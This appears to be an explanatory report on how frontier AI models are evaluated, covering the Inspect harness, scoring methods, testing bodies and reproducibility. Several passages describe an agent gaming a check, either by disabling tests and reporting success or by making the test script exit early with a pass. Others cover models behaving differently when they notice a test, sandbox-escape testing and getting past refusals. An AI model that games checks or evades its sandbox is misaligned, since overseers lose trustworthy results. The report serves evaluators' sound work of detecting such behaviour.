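# Open, reproducible evaluation of frontier AI models, and the staff and money that compulsory testing would need

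## What a model evaluation is and who runs one

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a planned test of what the model can do or tends to do, with a stated way of scoring. Companies that build products on AI models run evaluations constantly, mostly to check ordinary quality, such as whether a customer-service system refunds the right amount or whether a new version writes worse code than the previous one. Governments and AI developers use a smaller group of evaluations to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or escape its operators' control. They use the results to decide when to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

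Evaluations for danger focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The term has no precise definition, but the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, gives a working rule in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of its first year. The rule is to choose systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability, using the amount of computing that went into training as a rough guide. The institute acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

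### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator takes a short program that logs people in to a website and deletes the line that rejects an empty password, so that anyone can get in by leaving the password box blank. The evaluator gives the program to a model, asks it to find the flaw, and marks the reply correct if it identifies the missing check. The program, the request and the marking rule make up one task, and a model's single attempt at it is a run. A model's output is partly random, so the same model may find the flaw in one run and miss it in the next.

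A harder version has the model repair the program as well. A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The evaluator therefore puts it in a scaffold, the set of prompts, tools, memory and control loop that lets a model act as an agent. In the login task, the model writes a request to read a file, the scaffold fetches the file and returns its contents, and the exchange repeats until the model writes that it has finished or uses up its allowance. The evaluator runs the agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to keep a mistaken or hostile command from doing damage elsewhere.

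Scoring also changes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example with the same kind of flaw. Automatic tests in the example check, among other things, that the repaired program rejects an empty password. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent can write that it has repaired the login while the program still accepts empty passwords, and a scorer that looked only at the final message would mark the run correct.

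The evaluation harness is the software that gives tasks to the model, runs it, scores the results and records what happened. Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", and newcomers easily confuse the two. The difference matters because a score in an agent test measures the model and scaffold together. A model that overlooks a flaw when it can only read the login program's code may catch it when the scaffold includes a tool for running the program.

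A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. One well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, gives agents faults that users reported in popular Python projects and scores each repair by running the project's own tests. Benchmarks quickly become less useful as models improve. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 40% to more than 80% within a year. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score near the top, because it no longer shows which of them is stronger.

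Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. The evaluator in the login example might reword an unclear request, give the model more time to reason, or add a tool. The AI Security Institute also trains models further on the kind of task being tested and tries to get past their refusals. A determined criminal would do the same, so an evaluator who stops early will report a model as safer than it is. In 2024 the institute thought it was far from being able to claim that it had come close to the best performance a well-motivated user could get. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if the evaluator refines prompts on the same tasks used for scoring, so careful evaluators keep separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

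Success is therefore stronger evidence of what a model can do than failure is of what it can't. If the model finds the missing password check without having seen the answer, it can find such flaws, at least sometimes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all of many attempts at a task, the task is most often at fault.

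The vocabulary varies between documents. Anthropic calls a run a "trial". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and "testing run" for a series of such sets. These differences matter because many evaluators do not always spell out what they measured, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

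### Ability, tendency and safeguards

The login task is a test of ability, which specialists call a capability evaluation. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes another, in which a tester checks whether a chatbot gives correct information on dangerous topics such as virulence factors, the features that help a microbe cause disease. Most published benchmarks are capability evaluations, partly because these are the easiest to score.

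Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when it could behave otherwise. Suppose the agent in the login example cannot get its repair to pass the automatic tests. It could report that it is stuck, or it could disable the tests and report success, which is the kind of shortcut the International Network lists among the common faults evaluators should look for. Two models with equal programming skill might differ greatly in this respect, and for some purposes that difference would matter more than the skill. Pushing for the highest score would spoil this sort of test, because the evaluator wants to see what the model does under ordinary instructions. A model may also act differently when something in the task suggests that it is being tested. Some models mention this in their output, and evaluators can then report it, but a model that doesn't mention it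 may still have noticed.

Tests of safeguards measure how well a developer's protections hold, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. The tester plays the attacker. For example, the tester might ask for a program that uses the blank-password flaw to enter someone else's website. If the model refuses, the tester tries rewording the request, breaking it into harmless-looking pieces, or inventing a pretext. Such a test can prove that a safeguard is weak, but it is much less able to prove that one is strong, because a cleverer attacker may later defeat a protection that held through a week of attempts.

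These properties can interfere with one another. A model that refuses to discuss hacking will do badly on a hacking test, and an evaluator who relies on the score alone will mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on or off, and why. The distinction also affects what a developer must show before release. A model that cannot do a dangerous thing needs little protection against requests to do it. Once it can, the developer has to justify releasing it by its tendencies and safeguards, which are harder to measure.

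Testers use several methods. Automatic tests, with questions or agent tasks that software can score, are easy to repeat and cover a wide range, but they resemble real use only loosely, and the AI Security Institute warned against making strong claims based on them alone. The institute also employs specialists who work with a model, either going through the known steps of a crime or pursuing a broad aim such as making a lot of money. Uplift trials address the question of misuse most directly, by comparing people working with and without a model's help. If novices with an ordinary internet search do as well as novices with the model, the model has added little to the danger, whatever its score on a benchmark. These trials are slow and need careful design, and their methods remain unsettled. According to NIST, the US government's testing centre is taking comments on a draft guide to them until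 22 February 2027.

These tests are evaluations, not risk assessments. According to El Filali and Bedar, a risk assessment sets out which harms could occur, how likely they are and how severe, while an evaluation establishes whether particular failures occur, and how often, under stated conditions. Finding 80 of 100 planted flaws does not mean that a model has an 80% chance of causing a serious cyberattack. To estimate the risk from that score, someone also has to establish who would attack, what currently stops them, and how much of that obstacle the model removes.

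### From shared benchmarks to shared harnesses

Researchers measured earlier language models mainly with sets of short questions. El Filali and Bedar trace these benchmarks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding exercises, through its successor SuperGLUE to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects that frontier models have since effectively solved. Sharing the questions did not make the scores comparable, because details as small as the spacing of the text can change a result. In 2021 EleutherAI, a research collective that began with volunteers, released a shared harness that let different groups run many benchmarks through the same code. In November 2022 researchers at Stanford University followed with HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which ran 30 models on the same tests under the same conditions. By their count, the average model had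 previously been tested on only about 18% of that set. Britain's AI Security Institute released its own harness, *Inspect*, in May 2024. It is open-source, works with models from many companies, and has parts for building agents and sandboxes. Harnesses have since had to handle much longer tasks. Terminal-Bench, for example, has agents carry out whole technical jobs, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. The International Network now recommends that new evaluators use common frameworks such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, saying that home-made code introduces errors and makes results harder for others to repeat.

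### Who does the testing

Developers do the most evaluation. They test their own models during training and before release, with fuller access than anyone else, and they largely decide which results the public sees. They also have an interest in the outcome. The AI Security Institute gives this as a reason for having outside evaluators (organisations that test models they did not build), which can check a developer's claims and choose to look at risks the developer would have left out.

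Government institutes test for risks to national security and public safety, and can use secret information about attackers that private testers lack. The British institute has been building its team since November 2023. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISSI's work as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests, with a focus on cyberattack and on biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISSI also examines foreign models that anyone can download, including models from the Chinese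 companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

Non-profit groups such as METR, in California, develop test methods openly and apply them to frontier models, sometimes before release if the developer gives them access. Contractors build or run tests for a fee, often in a field where the client lacks specialists. For example, Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking skills for developers. A contractor may be as competent as a public institute, but its client is often the company whose model it is testing.

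Nobody in this small field can yet certify a model as safe. The AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for that in 2024, and in early 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, though El Filali and Bedar note that it specifies little about how.

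In the United States, outside testing depends on the developers' consent. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that the government had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, the administration had not said how it would monitor them, and CAISSI had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head. A law could require developers to submit every frontier model for testing before release, but it is unclear whether there would be the tools, people and money to do the testing.

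## How an evaluation harness turns a task into a score

Inspect is a good example of a harness because its code and documentation are public and many outside evaluators use it. The AI Security Institute develops it with Meridian Labs, an organisation founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. An evaluation in Inspect is a short piece of Python code that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions or jobs, the solver produces an answer to each one, and the scorer grades the answer. In Inspect, each question or job is called a "sample", and "task" means the whole evaluation, even when it contains thousands of samples.

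### A repair job in code

Apart from the import lines and the text of the hidden tests, the whole evaluation for repairing the blank-password login program might look like this:

```python
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy()])
def login_repaired():
    async def score(state, target):
        await sandbox().write_file("check.py", HIDDEN_TESTS)
        result = await sandbox().exec(["python", "check.py"])
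        return Score(value=CORRECT if result.success else INCORRECT)
    return score

@task
def repair_login():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="People can log in with a blank password. Repair login.py.",
            files={"login.py": "broken_login.py"},
        )],
        solver=react(tools=[bash(), python()]),
        scorer=login_repaired(),
        sandbox="docker",
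        message_limit=30,
    )
```

The evaluator starts it with a single command that names the model, and can test another company's model by changing the name.

The dataset here has one sample. Its input is the instruction the model will read, and its file is the broken program, which Inspect copies into the sandbox. Most samples also have a target, which is the right answer or guidance for grading. This one needs no target because the hidden tests determine the result. Mistakes in a dataset can affect the score without any warning. HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models pick the likeliest continuation of a short description, stores each right answer as a number counted from zero, while Inspect expects a letter. If an evaluator's conversion was off by one, every right answer would be marked wrong and a strong model would get a very low score.

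The solver tries to produce an answer to the sample. For a plain question, it may only send the text to the model and collect the reply. In the login example, the solver is `react`, a ready-made agent scaffold that lets the model keep working until it submits an answer. The solver passes on the full conversation, the final answer and the sandbox as the agent has altered it. Its settings can decide the outcome. A limit of 30 messages leaves room for about 14 commands and their results after the opening instructions, so an agent that works slowly but correctly may run out of messages before it has made the repair. Some evaluations let the agent try again after a wrong submission, which makes the test easier. Prompts can also contain mistakes, such as an instruction to use a tool the model doesn't have, so Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* asks authors to check that the prompt,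 tools and scorer agree. The AI Security Institute also built a solver that puts a person in the agent's place, so that evaluators can compare a model with a human doing the same job on the same machine.

At each step the solver sends the conversation so far through the model connection. Inspect supports more than 20 providers and can also run downloaded models locally. The connection often fails, because networks fail and providers limit how fast a customer may send requests, but a retry usually works. The model's reply may contain a request for a tool, such as `bash`, which runs typed commands. A tool that returns nothing, or returns an error for every command, does more damage than a failed connection, because the run continues and the model appears incompetent.

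Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it, so nothing happens inside unless Inspect has started it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The output of each command returns to the solver before the next step begins. A container (a lightweight isolated environment that shares the host machine's operating system) may crash partway through, or an agent may damage something outside it. The institute currently regards accidental damage as the main concern, but it also runs tests in which the agent deliberately tries to escape. The harness has faults too. In one recent batch of corrections, the institute fixed a fault that let an agent's commands go unrecorded in the transcript and another that left file permissions in the sandbox unenforced.

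Once the agent has finished, the scorer receives the conversation and the target, and it can also access the sandbox. In the example, it copies in tests that the agent has never seen, runs them, and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. Inspect then averages the verdicts over all the samples.

The log records the settings, the amount of text the model used, each sample's conversation and score, and any errors. Logs can reach several gigabytes, so evaluators use software to search them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Analysis* lists misconfigured environments, refusals and signs that the model noticed the test among the things to look for. An evaluator can correct a score later, and Inspect's editing function keeps the old value, the name of the person who changed it and the reason, as the institute's *Log Files* explains. But a log is an ordinary file, and its owner could change it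 without using that function. Logs therefore work well as an honest evaluator's own records, but they are much weaker evidence for a regulator who has reason to distrust the company that supplied them. Retrying an interrupted evaluation also runs code that the log names, which can be dangerous to someone who received the log from elsewhere, so the institute warns users to retry only logs they trust.

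### What happens to the runs that break

An average depends on which samples the evaluator counts. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, an evaluation of four samples produces one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring and one judge-model verdict that the software cannot read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because it divides the one right answer by the two samples that were scored. Counting the other two as failures would give 0.25. If both were right, the true accuracy would be 0.75.

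By default Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, so a crashed sample is left out of the average only if the evaluator has set the software to continue after errors. If the tested model ignores the required format, it gets a zero, but if the judge model does so, Inspect leaves the sample out of the average, because the judge is part of the measuring instrument. Excluding the instrument's failures is reasonable, but it can still bias a result. Containers have more time to crash during long agent runs, which are often the hardest, so leaving out the crashes may inflate the model's score. The log records how many samples went unscored, but readers can't see that number in a published table that gives only the accuracy.

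### Exact match, final state and judge models

Exact match compares the model's text with a stored answer. It is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same result every time. It works very well for capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters (the "flag"), because a model is unlikely to write the flag by accident. With ordinary answers, it can reject correct replies and accept wrong ones. If the stored answer is `2x+3`, it will reject `3+2x`, and a scorer that accepts the stored answer anywhere in the reply will mark 142 correct when the answer is 42. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* describes several remedies, such as comparing only numbers, reading only what follows the word "ANSWER", and testing whether two formulas are mathematically equivalent. These reduce the errors but don't remove them, because a correct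 answer still fails if the model ignores the required format.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most arguments over wording, but a model can get them right by ruling out the wrong options. Partly for this reason, the UK AI Security Institute writes open questions with answers that are typically 100 to 400 words long. Open questions are also closer to the use that worries governments, since a criminal asking for help with a weapon doesn't supply a list of possible answers.

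A check of the final state examines the result of the agent's work and ignores what the agent wrote about it. This is usually the most convincing way to score agents, but its reliability depends on the check. In the login example, the scorer passes the repair if the test script finishes without signalling failure, and the script has to load `login.py` to test it. An agent could add a line to `login.py` that shuts down any program that loads it and signals success. The script would then stop before its first test, and Inspect would record a correct repair. A check can also be too strict, for instance by requiring a particular error message that the instructions never mentioned.

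Agents may also find the answer without doing the work. SWE-bench Pro gives agents long programming tasks from real software projects, whose later versions may contain the finished solution. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, a catalogue of ready-made tests, lists two versions of this benchmark. It describes one as hiding the project's history and blocking access to GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code. Without these protections, a score could partly measure how well the agent looks up answers.

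Judge models grade answers that no simple rule can score, such as a page of advice on securing a database. Inspect gives the judge the question, the answer and the grading guidance, prompts it to end with a C for correct or an I for incorrect, and extracts that letter. The judge can make errors about the subject, accept a fluent answer that omits the essential step, or grade the same answer differently on another attempt. Inspect uses the tested model as the judge unless the evaluator names another, which is risky because a model that gets a fact wrong in its answer is likely to accept the same error when grading. The evaluator can name a different model or, as the UK AI Security Institute explains, have several judges grade independently and combine their grades. Judges that share a mistake will still agree on a wrong grade, so an expert needs to grade some of the answers by hand and compare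 the results.

The scoring method also affects how easily an evaluator can correct a mistake. Inspect can score a stored log again with a different scorer, so the evaluator can replace a faulty text rule or a poor judge without rerunning the agent. A final-state check usually needs the sandbox as the agent left it, so if the evaluator has deleted the sandbox, the agent must repeat the task.

For dangerous abilities, a final-state check is preferable wherever the task leaves something to check, as most hacking and programming tasks do. Much of the biological knowledge that evaluators test appears only as written advice, so they rely on judge models and experts to grade it.

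### Inspect beside other harnesses

The best-known alternatives to Inspect have different purposes, and their designs follow from them.

| Harness | Built for | Typical job | Usual scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Running many academic benchmarks through the same code | A short question | Probability of each option, or text match |
| HELM (Stanford) | Comparing many models under the same conditions | A question or short writing exercise | Accuracy, with other qualities such as robustness and toxicity |
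| Inspect | Testing frontier models, including agents, for governments and outside evaluators | Anything from a question to a long agent job | Any of the methods above |
| Harbor | Testing and improving agents in containers | An instruction, a container and a test script | Final state |

For many multiple-choice tests, EleutherAI's harness supplies the question followed by "Answer:" and reads the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. The most probable letter counts as the model's choice. The model does not have to write an answer, so it cannot fail by ignoring the format. NVIDIA, the chip company, built the same method into its own evaluation software to match EleutherAI's results. However, the harness needs access to the probabilities, which providers do not always reveal, and the model cannot reason in writing first. The method suits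 researchers comparing models they have downloaded, but it is a poor way to find the most that a current frontier model can do.

Harbor comes from the team that made Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of whole technical jobs. Harbor's *Motivation* describes the team's surprise that people were using Terminal-Bench to build their own evaluations, improve prompts and train models. The team had also found it hard to manage large numbers of jobs in containers. Terminal-Bench relied on a central program to interpret the output of each job's tests. Harbor removes that dependence by having each job's own test script write the result to a file. It also includes ready-to-run versions of popular coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. In Harbor's *Core Concepts*, an attempt at a job "produces a reward", which is a term from training. Using the same jobs for training and evaluation is convenient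 for developers, but a regulator then also has to check whether a model was trained on the jobs used to test it, because that training will raise its score above what its general ability would suggest.

The software company Quesma moved its benchmark CompileBench to Harbor because it wanted to work on the tasks rather than the code that runs them, according to its article *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor*. Evaluators no longer have to commit permanently to one harness, because an add-on lets Inspect run Harbor's tasks, and the institute's catalogue already includes dozens of them.

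### Why Apollo Research gave up its own framework

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had built its own lightweight harness and run tens of thousands of samples through it. Within a year of Inspect's release, it dropped this harness and began writing all its new evaluations in Inspect. The reasons it gave in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* mostly concern duplicated effort. Every evaluator needs secure sandboxes and a way to run many samples at once, and Apollo expected Inspect to supply features that would have taken its staff months to build. It had also found it painful to rewrite its evaluations whenever a partner used different software.

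Apollo weighed four drawbacks of switching to a general-purpose harness. It would lose control over basic design decisions, and it already disagreed with one, preferring its own harness's stricter checks on data types. A general-purpose harness is more complicated than one built for a single team, which can make faults harder to find. New features might take longer to arrive because someone else would decide what to build first. Moving the existing evaluations could take weeks and introduce bugs.

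During a three-month trial, Apollo's staff ran into various problems with Inspect but thought none of them fundamental. Apollo had worried that new features would come slowly, but the developers added several by the morning after Apollo asked for them, and often answered complicated questions within hours. Apollo's staff were impressed and expected the team to maintain the software for at least a few years. This quick support depended on a small and unusually responsive group, then led by Allaire at the institute. If many countries required testing and most evaluators used Inspect, a fault in it or a lapse in its upkeep would affect nearly all of them at once. More than 240 people have now contributed to the code, which lowers that risk somewhat.

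### The institute's Engineering Playbook

Inspect covers only part of what a testing body needs. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a guide to the rest, which it introduced in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The guide divides the work into five layers called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale.

In this toolkit, Evaluate is the harness and Isolate covers the sandboxes, whose protection should match the danger of the test. The UK AI Security Institute separately considers which tools a model may use, how well the sandbox protects the machine underneath, and what the model can reach over a network. A test of hacking skill might give the agent a full set of tools but cut it off from the internet. Docker containers are enough for simpler jobs. Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, can simulate more complex environments, and Proxmox provides complete virtual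 machines for high-risk evaluations. METR, Apollo and the US government's testing centre have all adopted parts of the toolkit with the institute's help.

Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so the organisation can audit those calls and control their cost. Run gives researchers a machine, data, computing power and a way to put finished applications into service. Scale provides supercomputer-level capacity for hosting the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. An evaluator needs Scale to study a large downloaded model on its own machines, but not to test models through developers' own connections.

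The institute spent two years building this system. It says much of this kind of work is invisible, rarely documented and "developed from scratch by every team that attempts ...". The Playbook should spare newcomers some of that effort, and they can adopt the system one layer at a time. But it links to code only where the institute has been able to release it, and a new testing body would still have to find engineers to run the system. METR, for example, built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect.

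### How Inspect Evals is built and maintained

Evaluators also need tests to run. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests written for Inspect, began in 2024 as a joint project of the institute, the British non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire complained that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, with much duplicated work and little peer review. The collection had more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026.

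The maintainers have favoured tests that come from a credible laboratory or academic group, that other researchers already use, and that frontier models do not yet pass easily. They prefer agent tasks to simple questions and try to fill gaps in the subjects covered. They also want a published result for at least one frontier model, so that they can check a new version of the test against it. These criteria produce a dependable library of established benchmarks, but they make it harder to add a test for a danger that nobody has measured before.

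Volunteers did much of the early work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes groups that worked for five weeks, each with one technical project manager and five to ten engineers. After a week of introduction, a volunteer wrote a plan covering the benchmark's scope, method and scoring, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed it. The volunteer then wrote the code, and pairs of volunteers checked each other's work on part of the data. The institute paid for development and maintenance, and the foundation Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer groups.

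As part of the quality checks, automatic tests covered the code, including any custom tools and scorers, as the institute's standard for evaluations of autonomous systems required. People read the logs to check that the samples were solvable, that broken tools weren't holding models back, and that models weren't passing by some trick. Contributors then ran frontier models on the new version and compared the scores with the published ones. A gap of more than 5% required an investigation. Abbas and colleagues found such gaps fairly common, because benchmark authors often leave out details of how they configured the model.

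This comparison is imprecise because contributors often tested only 10–20% of the data, or as much as $100 would buy, to save money. If a model gets half the answers right, its score on 100 randomly chosen questions will miss its true score by more than five percentage points about a third of the time. Chance alone could therefore make a faithful copy fail the check or let a slightly faulty one pass. The check would still catch a badly broken scorer, which is probably more important.

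Maintaining the project took more labour than it could pay for. In an undated appeal on the funding website Manifund, the maintainers reported that budget constraints and a new tax requirement had cut their capacity to 1.2 full-time posts. They were trying to respond to proposed changes within three days, and sometimes had to handle urgent requests from prominent users in about 24 hours.

Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. Its *About the Register* gives two reasons. Different tests needed different versions of the same supporting software, which made it hard to keep old results reproducible while letting users install everything together. Thorough checks on every submission also put contributors off and took too much of the maintainers' time. Contributors now keep the code in their own public repositories and add a register entry that points to one exact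 version. Software confirms that this version exists. Claude then checks that the descriptions are accurate and looks for security problems in the code, such as attempts to steal passwords. A human maintainer can overrule Claude's objections.

New entries no longer have to meet the old quality standards. The maintainers plan to show users how far each test meets them and let users decide how much that matters. This is a sensible way to share research, but a test on the register may not be sound, so a regulator would have to examine it before requiring it.

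The rules for existing tests tightened as well. In the spring of 2026, anyone could still submit corrections, provided that a person had reviewed and tested any code written by an AI agent, according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*. By 23 November, the London non-profit Generality Labs was maintaining the collection, and only contributors approved in advance could submit code changes, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else can report a fault and upload the logs that show it, and the maintainers will look into how serious it is.

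## What must be fixed and recorded for a result to be reproduced

The Inspect Evals register points to one exact version of a test's code, but the score also depends on the model, the scaffold, the sandbox and the judge, which can all change while the code stays the same. How much of this an evaluator has to hold fixed depends on which of three different checks people mean by "reproduced".

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model repaired 63% of a set of broken login programs. A regulator could recompute the score from the evaluator's logs and scoring code. A second team could repeat the test by running the model on the same programs again. Or someone could cross-check the result by measuring the same skill with other programs and another scoring method. If the model was lucky the first time, the score may pass the first check and fail the second. Even a score that passes both may be misleading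 if the model does well on these programs and badly on most others.

| Check | Problems it can reveal | What to fix or record |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Scoring errors, selective counting | Complete logs and final files, scoring code, the judge model with its instructions and verdicts, the treatment of failed runs |
| Repeating | Luck, settings that nobody wrote down | All of the above, plus the model version, prompt, sampling settings, scaffold, tool versions, token and time budget, and sandbox image |
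| Cross-checking | Results peculiar to one set of tasks | A definition of the ability, whether safeguards were on, and how hard each team tried to elicit it |

### Recomputing a score from its logs

Recomputing a result repeats only the scoring, but the score depends on rules that evaluators often leave unstated. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) rescored published outputs from several benchmarks, changing only the scoring rule. On short exercises, scores moved only slightly, by 0.6 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, and by 1.0 on GPQA, a set of science questions.

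The scoring rule mattered much more for agents. In τ-bench, an agent uses tools to handle customer-service requests. A scorer can compare either the final state of the company's database with the correct one or the agent's tool calls with an expected list. That choice moved scores by 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest gap, 20.9 points, came from MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions. The same entries had a pass rate of 34.2% if passing meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. Both are valid pass rates, so a reader can't interpret either one without knowing how passing was defined.

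Runs that produce nothing to score cause a similar problem. Two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o, SWE-agent and Agentless, attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. The agents' scores differ by 15.6 points if missing repairs count as failures and by 13.3 points if only submitted repairs count.

A score cannot be recomputed exactly if doing so requires calling a judge model again. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 requests, then repeated the comparison with the same version, the same instructions and the temperature at zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next piece of text, and setting it to zero is meant to remove that chance. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the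 requests. Changing the judge's instructions, mainly by asking for a verdict without reasoning, lowered the overall score by 4.09 points.

Judges can be steadier than this on average. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, graded four systems three times with the same judge. The overall scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the ranking never changed. That is steady enough for comparing systems, but not for a regulator who wants to know whether one particular answer gave usable help with a weapon, because an average can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions. An evaluator should therefore store every verdict and the judge's explanation. A regulator can then recompute the published score exactly, and call the judge again as a separate test of its reliability.

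### Repeating a test

A second team will usually get a somewhat different score even if it copies everything. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 agent set-ups on four scientific jobs, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, and ran each set-up five times per job. In 42% of cases, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. Among serious attempts, 53.9% of the variation in scores came from rerunning the same set-up, and the researchers concluded that comparing set-ups reliably takes about five runs each. The variation can remain even when scores are averaged over many tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 complete runs of one set-up on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of tool use, scored between 57.9% and 76.8%. Part of that spread came from the scorer, which generates new grading criteria for each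 task every time.

Differences in set-up add to this variation, and differences in the prompt are among the most important. The same LLaMA-65B, an early model from Meta, scored 63.7 on the MMLU exam with evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8 with EleutherAI's harness. Masters and colleagues attribute the gap to the prompt templates and to how each program extracted the answer, and they cite another case where the choice of template changed the MMLU scores of Mistral's models by up to 24.6 points. Prompts also determine how much information an agent gets about its job. Wiedmann and colleagues varied this from no extra information to a full recipe, and it affected the score more than model size did on all three jobs where they could make the comparison.

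Scaffolds have effects of similar size. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 τ-bench tasks with each of the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds, changing only the scaffold and keeping the temperature at zero. GPT-4o solved 10 tasks with its best scaffold and 6 with its worst. With one attempt per task, some of that difference may be chance, but the same scaffold came last for all three models.

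Changing the limit on an agent's time or text can raise or lower its score. When Wiedmann and colleagues raised the time limit from 5 minutes towards 20, their small and medium models finished more often but scored worse on the jobs they finished. The large model improved on both counts. The researchers suspect that weaker agents used the extra time to continue with a bad approach until they had something to submit. A second team therefore needs to know the exact limit, which a phrase like "enough time" does not give.

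Tools that reach the live internet are especially hard to keep constant, because pages change and may come to include the test's answers. In the MiroEval gradings, one system's score for factual accuracy ranged from 70.0 to 73.7, probably because the judge's web searches returned different results. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 2,400 research problems, deals with this by giving every agent the same literature search tool. The tool can hide papers published after a set date, so an agent tested next year will search the same collection as one tested today.

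The sandbox image, the saved copy of files and software from which each sandbox starts, must be fixed and recorded because small updates can alter a test without anyone noticing. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and compared the results question by question. On one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, they could compare nothing because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same recipe had selected different questions. On another, the official records for one family of models contained only empty answers, all marked wrong, while the rerun produced real answers and slightly higher scores. The empty answers came from a fault in how the model was served, which a published average would have hidden.

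### Why a hosted model cannot be fully pinned

Most outside evaluators reach a frontier model through the developer's interface, or API. They send text to a named address (an endpoint) and receive text back, but can't see which model produced it. Some names are aliases that the company can redirect to a newer version. For example, on the day DeepSeek released an updated version of R1, Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, began serving it at the old endpoint under the same name.

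Even an unchanged model can behave differently from day to day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) lists causes that customers can neither see nor control, including the software and hardware that run the model, stored intermediate results, and the number of requests the provider processes together. These can change the order in which computers add numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different totals. When two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model writes, and in an agent run everything afterwards may differ. Providers also store a model's numbers at different levels of precision to save money. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts, could by default send one request to a 4-bit copy of a model and the next to an 8-bit copy.

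*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tried to measure how often hosted models change by querying 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It requested a single token each time and checked whether the probabilities behind it had shifted. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so testing such a model through someone else's service gives up much of the benefit of having public weights. The result doesn't establish that closed models are more stable, because the method works only where a provider reveals the probabilities.

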